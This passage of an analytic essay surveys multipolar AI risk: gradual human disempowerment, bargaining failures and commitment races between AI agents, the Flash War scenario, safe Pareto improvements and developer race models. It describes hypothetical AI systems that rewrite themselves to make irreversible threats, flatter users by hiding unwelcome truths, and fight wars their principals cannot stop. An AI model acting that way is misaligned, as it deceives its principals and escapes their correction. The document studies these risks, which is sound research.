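Christiano's conclusion therefore holds if keeping people in control costs a firm little more than their upkeep, but not if supervision takes away a large part of the firm's growth. Defenders of Critch's side expect a large loss of growth, because an organisation that waits days for a human meeting would compete with others whose software could simulate the meeting in seconds. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of this loss. It would vary between industries, and it might shrink if a board needed to settle only general aims and could leave daily decisions to a system it had good reason to trust.

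Christiano had other reasons to think the process would be slow. Taxes commonly transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. Capital might move to countries with low taxes, but he expected that to work even more slowly, and to matter less than the property that changes hands in wars. He thought that if competition did threaten human values, it would most likely be through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that saved at different rates. He therefore wanted to discuss the treaties that could prevent such wars, and he thought the differences between Critch's four versions had little bearing on them.

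### Small advantages and the problem of cooperation

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when several groups have powerful AI and none is secure. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In the first, a subculture develops that cares more about efficiency. Each of its gains is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture into negotiating limits, but the gains add up, and the first culture begins to dominate the second. By then the first culture's leaders have too little power to restrain the subculture, and the second culture lets a similar one develop to keep up.

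The table above shows how this could happen. A growth rate one tenth below the average might escape notice in any one year, yet an owner growing at that rate would lose most of their original share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. But Critch's argument requires regulators to miss the accumulated result as well as the separate steps, and a country that is losing ground to a rival usually notices. Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown because they were few enough to bargain and strong enough to accept large losses while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He assumed that their AI advisers would tell them honestly about the danger.

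Christiano questioned why those who want only power would have an advantage over people who care about human flourishing, since the latter can also invest for influence. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy or fund the efficient subculture. Its branches in the two cultures would then cooperate easily because they shared a simple aim, whereas human values are hard to express and bargain over.

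This claim goes well beyond ordinary competition, and Christiano asked for a concrete case. He imagined American and Chinese widget industries. To overwhelm their home cultures together, they would have to help each other, for instance by sharing technical insights. But an American firm that gave its insights to Chinese competitors would earn less than one that sold them, so the market would select against the behaviour Critch's argument depends on. Selling the insights would also be the best policy for the United States.

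In reply, Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. When two firms buy from each other and each adds a large mark-up, both may do better by cutting it. But two firms that served their shareholders faithfully could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to firms that have stopped serving anyone. Critch said he planned to collect the confusions in the discussion into a new post, and the exchange ended without the example Christiano had asked for. The story doesn't depend on such deals, though, because firms that compete with one another at every step can still push out human supervision if it is expensive enough.

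Another objection is that competition may put less pressure on real firms than these scenarios require. One reader, who counted Critch's post among the most important on its subject, noted that nearly every version of the scenario assumes that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate too far. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could address most of these factors. Critch himself cites research that found races towards higher safety standards as well as lower ones, and differences between industries. Weaker competitive pressure would at least give governments time, and it would do more if something permanently shielded the slower firms, such as a legal requirement that every competitor had to meet.

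### Gradual disempowerment

Critch starts with firms and has governments fail to restrain them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with the reasons why firms and governments serve people today. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they cannot work without them, and Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence as the more important influence, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. AI that could replace people in nearly every role would weaken both influences. (They call institutions "aligned" when these broadly satisfy what people want, a much wider meaning than intent alignment.)

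People influence the economy through what they buy, and they can buy what they want largely because firms pay them for their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output in the United States, and that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI can do those other tasks too, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what firms produce.

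States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government cannot ignore all its taxpayers, and police or soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on the profits of AI with a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison supports their claim that AI profits would weaken this dependence, but it is little evidence of how far, since even the harshest oil state has needed human guards and administrators.

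Their account of culture has no counterpart in the Production Web. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, which roughly limited how harmful an idea could become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could flourish even while the people around it did badly.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any sudden leap in AI ability. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but have less and less say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain necessities. In their simplified model, adapted from economic research, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not be a reliable sign of safety.

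A falling share of wealth can also disempower people in absolute terms, even while their wealth grows, because some goods are in fixed supply. In the savings calculation, an owner who saves 95 per cent but earns half the average return becomes about 83 times richer while the economy grows 10,000-fold. But AI-run businesses could bid against this owner for land and energy. If the price of land rose in step with the economy, the owner could afford less than a hundredth as much land as before.

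Kulveit and colleagues add to Critch's story mainly by explaining why one institution might not rescue another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy that classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. The state could meet those needs by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only shift the burden. Citizens would depend on the state for their living at the same time as it stopped depending on them for revenue. If the state also protected them from manipulative AI content, it would gain control over what they read. Companies, meanwhile, would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

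Kulveit and colleagues list several remedies, including measuring human influence, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and using AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect direct limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gave up the economic benefits could lose ground to countries that did not. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

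In the 2021 exchange, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct this century because several cultures gradually gave up control of their technology. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to advanced AI and go extinct as a result. Both figures are personal judgments, without a calculation that others could check.

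### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes responding to the paper, raises the same difficulty that Christiano found in Critch's story. Wages may vanish, but people will still own the capital. Competition gives them no reason to hand it over, because an owner can let an AI system invest unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might drive those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would also remain the paying audience for culture.

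On this view, most people might well lose power, but they would lose it to other people. According to the notes, a few dozen individuals lead the governments and companies that matter most in AI. With truthful AI advisers, these leaders would see that they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to agree on preventing it. The notes offer a guess that a world in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

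If a small elite ends up with everything, no alternative would have suited its members better. The result would be a structural risk, and perhaps a terrible one, but not a coordination failure among the people who held power. The outcome clearly meets the definition used here only if the owners and rulers lose as well.

Kulveit defended that version in the discussion below the notes. Property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so the argument from ownership depends even more on the state. Owners can also keep legal title after losing control. Medieval kings had a real say over the taxes collected for them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but today he has almost no say over it. Kulveit added that heads of companies and governments often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A government's AI systems would probably be loyal to the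 government as an institution. Making them loyal to a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist that.

Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to others. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal authority can become empty, but not the idea that those who hold it fail to notice. The participant thought the history resembled an open AI takeover more than a gradual one.

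*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest case for the paper. Suppose that about twenty companies produce leading AI systems, which do not seek power but are not quite faithful either. People who deploy them freely gain status and wealth, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths about where events are heading. Eventually even the companies' leaders lack an honest adviser. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds this coherent but not very threatening. Buyers need truthful answers wherever they can check them, that honesty may well carry over to other subjects, and employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. It also suggests that a slow process leaves time to respond, with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the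 process wears away people's means of responding.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. He finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without serious resistance, as they describe, because people act on how they interpret events. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to displace people could lead to movements and laws that change the outcome.

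The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and they give reasons to expect resistance to weaken, including surveillance that could break up protests before they grew. Critch's third version has citizens demanding a shutdown. But in both accounts the opposition comes late and loses, and neither explains why it could not come earlier, while firms and states still need workers and soldiers. Jedlička claims only that events are unlikely to unfold exactly as the gradual scenarios suggest, and he doesn't say that conflict would make the outcome safer. His "social singularity" is a break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. It could stop firms from automating further or start a struggle over who controls the machines.

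## How faithful AI agents could end in conflict

Carl Shulman's reply to Critch relies on a few powerful governments with honest AI advisers seeing a disaster coming and agreeing to prevent it. But governments have often failed to reach agreements that would have spared them terrible wars, and stupidity and bad faith are not the only explanations. If the other explanations also apply to AI agents, faithful agents could fight each other in ways that harm their principals.

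### Why parties fight when both would gain from a settlement

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though they are costly. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war produces. In his example, two parties dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

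More generally, if A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' losses from fighting are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever either side loses something by fighting, provided the parties don't enjoy gambling for such stakes and can divide the prize. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the parties from finding or keeping a deal in the range. It isn't enough to say that each side expected to gain from war, or that no higher authority stood in the way.

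One obstacle is private information combined with a motive to misstate it. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders gave such warnings little weight because Russia would have had reason to issue them even if it was bluffing. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its army's recent reforms and about Russian weaknesses. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it. A party can back its words with an action that a bluffer would be reluctant to take, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that the actions that best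 distinguish resolve from bluff often create a real risk of war.

A settlement can also fail because the parties cannot bind themselves to keep it. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time, the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. A surprise attack is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to either side. Each would need at least 60 to refrain from attacking, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, since the powers of 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks smaller advantages matter because they narrow the bargaining range and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

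He considers shifts in power a more common cause of war. Suppose A and B will divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and that a war this year would settle both divisions. A would win a war this year with probability 0.2, and next year with probability 0.8. As before, fighting costs each side 10. Next year A can demand 90, because fighting would be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to B. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B gets only 100 + 10 = 110 by keeping the peace, compared with 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 by attacking now. Both would do better if A could promise B 60 next year, but A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. B therefore attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. A could prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength, if it could do so reliably. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to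 war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states competing over advanced AI.

Finally, some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery may prefer to fight rather than accept the result, and Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem.

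### A fight between two faithful agents

Private information alone can cause a fight between agents that serve their principals perfectly. Suppose agents A and B are dividing a prize of 100, and each side loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. A strong A would win a fight with probability 0.7, and a weak A with probability 0.5. Only A knows whether it is strong or weak. B makes a single offer, and if A refuses, they fight.

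If A is strong, it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it accepts no less than 60. If A is weak, it expects 50 − 10 = 40 and accepts no less than 40. B therefore has two sensible offers, 60 and 40. In the table, *q* is the probability B assigns to A being weak.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | A accepts and B keeps 40 | 40 |
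| 40 | A accepts and B keeps 60 | They fight and B expects 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 + 40*q* |

The low offer is better for B whenever *q* exceeds 0.5. At *q* = 0.7 it is worth 48 to B, so a faithful agent will make it. If B's estimate is accurate, there is a 30 per cent chance of a fight that destroys 20. If they fight, A expects 60 and B expects 20, though both would have done better by dividing the prize 70 to 30.

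If B's agent were more generous, its principal would get 8 fewer points on average, so that would not count as a repair. A's agent also can't solve the problem by truthfully announcing that A is strong. If B believed such announcements, a weak A could make one too and get 60 instead of 40, so B learns nothing from them.

This kind of fight becomes less likely as the damage from fighting grows. If fighting took 40 from each side, the two offers would fall to 30 and 10, and B would make the lower one only if *q* exceeded 0.8. If it took 70, even a strong A would gain nothing by refusing. Private information therefore explains a lawsuit or a limited trade war between faithful agents better than it explains mutual ruin. Something else must keep the parties from giving way in a ruinous fight, such as a policy of refusing poor offers even when refusal does great harm.

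### What changes when AI agents bargain

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, has studied where such refusals might come from. In his research agenda for the organisation, Jesse Clifton warned that failed bargaining between AI systems could, at worst, cause human extinction or something worse. Torges builds on that agenda in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* and argues that neither alignment nor intelligence is enough to prevent such failures. He notes that both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis came close to nuclear war, even though they would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. He thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to reach a settlement even if both had been superintelligent.

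One reason is that many agreements are usually possible, and the parties may use different rules to choose among them. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 plots of land between their principals. Each plot is worth 1 to either principal, but B's principal can use at most 50. Two well-known rules give different divisions. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each side 50 plots. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got. Since A's side could have got 100 plots and B's side 50, A's side gets about 67 and B's side about 33. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, they demand about 117 plots between them, and each may think the other is trying to cheat it.

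The agents could look for a higher rule to choose between the two, but that rule would also favour one side, so they would disagree about it in the same way. This is one reason Torges doubts that developers can safely leave the problem to their systems. He concedes that sufficiently reasonable agents might agree on a rule through argument, but he sees no guarantee that development will produce such agents.

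Conflict can also arise because agents reach different estimates from the same information. Fearon assumed that fully rational parties would not do this, so any disagreement between them had to come from private information. Torges drops that assumption. An agent's estimate of how an unfamiliar opponent will behave depends partly on its priors, the assumptions it starts with. In a trained system, these may come from random starting values or from the opponents it happened to meet in training. In the example above, if only 40 per cent of the As were weak but B's training had led it to estimate 70 per cent, B would make the low offer and end up fighting 60 per cent of the time.

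Torges expects such mismatches mainly between systems that different developers have trained separately, because systems tend to do well with partners like those they trained with. His evidence is an analogy with human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. He cites research in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies he cites also found that people cooperated less with members of other cultures than with members of their own. He calls this weak evidence, since distrust of strangers could also explain the lower cooperation.

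### Commitment races

A policy of refusing unfair offers can leave an agent much worse off in one negotiation and still benefit its principal overall, because opponents that know about the policy will make better offers. Torges suggests that agents might acquire such policies from competitive training or by imitating people. Agents might also adopt them deliberately, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that they would then have reason to do so quickly.

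His starting point is Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash. Similarly, an agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it will make threats itself if it expects to gain from them. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does.

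DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before either finds out. Suppose the resource is worth 100, the sides are equally strong, and fighting costs each of them 20:

| | B waits | B locks in 60 |
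|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

If A thinks B will lock in its demand with probability *r*, locking in its own demand is worth 60 − 30*r* to A, and waiting is worth 50 − 10*r*. Locking in is therefore better whenever *r* is below one half. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each locks in half the time, and they fight a quarter of the time. Each gets 45 on average, although each would get 50 if both waited.

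Kokotajlo worries mainly that the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. All of them would benefit from learning more about one another first, but each gains by committing early. He imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

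Kokotajlo argues that threats and damaging fights, though fairly rare among people, may not be as rare among AI systems, because an AI system may be able to bind itself simply by changing its code and prove to others that it has done so. He adds that it may be harder to retaliate against and may have less reason to protect its reputation. He also considers the objection that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but would not rely on it.

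All these replies are conjectures about future systems, and Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held. The race also depends on when the other side sees a commitment. There would be little point in making one it could never see, and it could settle for 40 and avoid the fight if it saw the commitment at once. The danger is greatest when commitments are irreversible and become visible too late for the other side to adapt.

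### The Flash War

A commitment to retaliate automatically may be impossible to undo in time. In the Flash War, another of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons. In the first version, both hope to deter an attack by setting their systems to annihilate the enemy and its allies if the systems detect one. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the second version, deterrence relies on people who watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction misinforms one of these teams, and the war again kills everyone.

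Critch accepts that people could call this an accident, and that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But he thinks the practice of deterring threats with threats is an equally essential cause. Suppose each country's system has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, independently of the other. The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years is then 63 per cent, and perfecting one country's system would only reduce it to about 40 per cent. Neither country will want to dismantle its deterrent alone if it thinks doing so would invite an attack.

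Both versions begin with a malfunction, so they are poor evidence that faithful and competent agents would fight. In the comments beneath the story, Shulman argued that Critch's scenarios were hard to bring about without an extreme failure to align individual systems. Clifton replied with a version of the Flash War that involved neither such a failure nor leaders who knowingly took enormous risks.

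In Clifton's version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are excellent at making them. The systems mostly try to do what their leaders want, but they bargain poorly and make hair-trigger commitments. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that making them is the best strategy and won't lead to catastrophe. The commitments are triggered as in Critch's story. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that leaving the systems in charge is still their best chance. The systems remain unsure how determined the other side is and keep fighting until humanity is extinct or beyond recovery.

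Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI was powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he expected it to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. He accepted that bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but thought that on average the outcome should not surprise leaders. The systems would have given them calibrated forecasts, in which the stated probabilities match how often things happen.

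Clifton was less certain. Leaders might see a system outperform people in many fields and wrongly assume that it was also better at bargaining. Competition could make them deploy it without proper testing, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. He added that if leaders could judge how well their systems bargained, that might be because researchers had already worked on cooperation between AI systems and built the simulations and inspection tools needed to test this skill.

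An accurate forecast of the risk doesn't rule out conflict. In the bargaining example, B's agent can report the 30 per cent risk exactly, and its principal will still prefer the low offer. But few leaders would accept a 30 per cent chance of annihilation for slightly better terms, so Shulman's argument is strongest where the stakes are highest, provided the warning comes before the commitments are final. Clifton's scenario requires systems that are bad at bargaining and also bad at detecting this. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how often the two weaknesses would occur together, though researchers have since placed language models in simulated military crises.

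### Letting agents inspect each other

If private information causes fights, one remedy is to let the agents inspect each other, which may be easier with software than with a government's intentions. DiGiovanni notes that AIs could hand a task to other agents bound to instructions that outsiders can audit. That could give others reason to believe the kind of conditional promise that resolves a prisoner's dilemma.

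If B could inspect A's strength in the bargaining example, it would offer 60 to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, and they would never fight. At *q* = 0.7, B's average would rise from 48 to 54, but A would gain nothing, since a strong A gets 60 and a weak A gets 40 with or without the inspection. A therefore has no reason to accept even a small burden or security risk unless B shares its gain. If *q* were 0.4, B would offer A 60 without an inspection, so a weak A would lose 20 by allowing one.

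Inspection may also reveal more than the parties want to share. If Japan had revealed its plan of attack in 1904 to prove its strength, it would have lost some of that strength. Kokotajlo expects openness to intensify commitment races in some settings, because agents that can read each other's reasoning can't bluff, which gives them more reason to commit before they think further. And if two agents have already committed to incompatible ideas of fairness, inspection will reveal the disagreement but not settle it.

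### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. The idea is to make conflict less destructive while the agents keep bargaining as if it were just as destructive as before.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed one form of this, later called a surrogate goal, in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose criminals might threaten to destroy a firm's factory. The firm could build its agent to care about a worthless object as much as it cares about the factory. If the criminals threaten the object instead, the agent gives in exactly as often as it would have for the factory. When it refuses and they carry out the threat, the firm loses only the object. The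 criminals lose nothing by switching if carrying out the new threat is no worse for them than carrying out the old one.

Another form is renegotiation. Two agents bargain as usual, but if they are about to fight, each proposes a settlement that is better for both than fighting, and they accept it if their proposals match. In the bargaining example, a strong A refuses 40, which shows that it is strong because a weak A would have accepted. The two can then divide the prize 70 to 30 instead of fighting for an expected 60 and 20, so each gains 10.

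This works only if the prospect of renegotiation doesn't change how the agents bargain beforehand. If A is weak, it would now like to refuse as well, since it would get 70 by passing for strong. Even if A behaves as before, B has a reason to be tougher, because the low offer is now worth 60*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 30*q* to B, which exceeds 40 once *q* is above one third. At *q* = 0.4, B would have offered 60 without renegotiation, but now it offers 40. DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and he says that how to define this condition exactly is an open question.

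Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found efficient methods for deciding whether one exists in some cases, but showed that other cases are at least as hard as problems with no known efficient general method.

In a comment on DiGiovanni's agenda, one critic argued that smart agents would solve the problem by making unfair demands unprofitable. For example, in the game where each side can lock in a demand for 60, B could give way to that demand slightly less than two thirds of the time and fight otherwise. Demanding 60 would then earn A slightly less than 50 on average, so A would do better not to try. DiGiovanni replied that this deters A only if A knows B's policy before it commits. B's policy can't deter A if A has already locked in its demand because it expected B to give way.

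DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but he worries that earlier decisions could prevent this. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for this case, and plans to test whether today's models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. In his guide to that work, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), he was still seeking collaborators for the next steps. He acknowledges that even clear failures in such tests would be uncertain evidence about later systems. He has also found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when he gives them substantial background.

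## Races between AI developers

Agents that bargain badly will do less harm if their developers have had time to test and correct them. But a developer may take less time than it would like because it expects its rivals to hurry.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The larger *μ* is, the more the outcome depends on capability.

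Only the winner's safety matters. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ* on average. But the team might have won anyway, with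 probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk. This costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety is one half and so is the chance of disaster. Both teams would be better off taking full precautions, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disasters. The race is therefore a coordination failure.

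If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they rarely win and so have little to lose by lowering safety. If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must set its own safety more than Δ below *s*, which gives it an expected payoff of a little less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, which is low when its lead is small and enmity is high.

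With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk, and the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk most when skill matters more. With two teams that are bitter enemies and *μ* = 3, the risk is 15 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 30 per cent if it also knows its rival's.

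Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in the original model choose once and never see what the others do. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds, in which a careless team moves faster but risks a setback that becomes more likely the more often it breaks the safety rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the public may find out about a careless team and refuse its products. If two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and carelessness doubles a team's speed, a careless team with a careful rival takes two thirds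 of the market instead of half. If the only drawback of precautions is the time they take, a team gains from carelessness only when the chance of exposure is below one quarter. Customers, courts and regulators, which the original model leaves out, can therefore remove the incentive to race.

It also assumes that safety work always slows development, but some of it improves the product, since customers want systems that follow instructions. The model treats enmity between firms as fixed, although they could reduce it by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one such agreement, in which firms promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

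Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops perhaps the least realistic assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. In his model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, and each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 per cent.

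In this model, laboratories hurry because arriving early helps them win a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the prize before the second cause closes over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the second cause closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

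Gan calls his numbers illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest in the model to produce that result. The model can therefore show how large the effect of a race might be, but it is not evidence that developers are racing.

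The two models consider different kinds of openness, which explains why their findings seem to disagree. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals shows a team only how far ahead or behind it is, and this makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, publishing capability findings lets every laboratory catch up. If all of them published at once, nobody could gain a lead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan adds that real publications arrive late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals.

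### Which game developers are playing

In the stag hunt introduced earlier, a developer does best to be careful if the probability *p* it assigns to its rival being careful is at least two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is better by 1 point whatever the value of *p*.

Verification can therefore end a race of the first kind. Suppose a developer intends to rush because it thinks its rival is as likely to rush as to be careful. An inspector then examines the rival, using a test that all careful developers pass and half of rushing developers also pass. If the rival passes, *p* rises from one half to two thirds, which is just enough for the developer to be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect inspector changes nothing unless rushing is penalized. If the inspector catches half the rushers, the penalty must exceed 2 points to outweigh the 1 point gained by rushing.

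The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will be careful. If care is worthwhile only when all three of a developer's rivals are careful too, and the rivals decide independently, the developer needs to be about 87 per cent sure of each one to be two thirds sure of all three.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. With two bitter rivals, unknown capabilities and *μ* = 1, a team that knows its rival will take full precautions still does best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, so trust alone wouldn't stop the race.

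Developers' incentives may also differ from one decision to another. Torges considers an agreement to build systems that bargain in compatible ways. Such an agreement needs no monitoring, because a developer that broke it would also harm itself. The developers could still disagree about whose version to adopt, and in a close race each may settle on a design before it sees the other's.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects that case. It argues that racing makes AI more dangerous, that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing encourages opponents to race as well. If so, racers are misjudging their own interests, and there may be no dilemma. Developers may also like the pace they are setting. In that case there is no coordination failure among them, even if the result is bad for everyone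 else.

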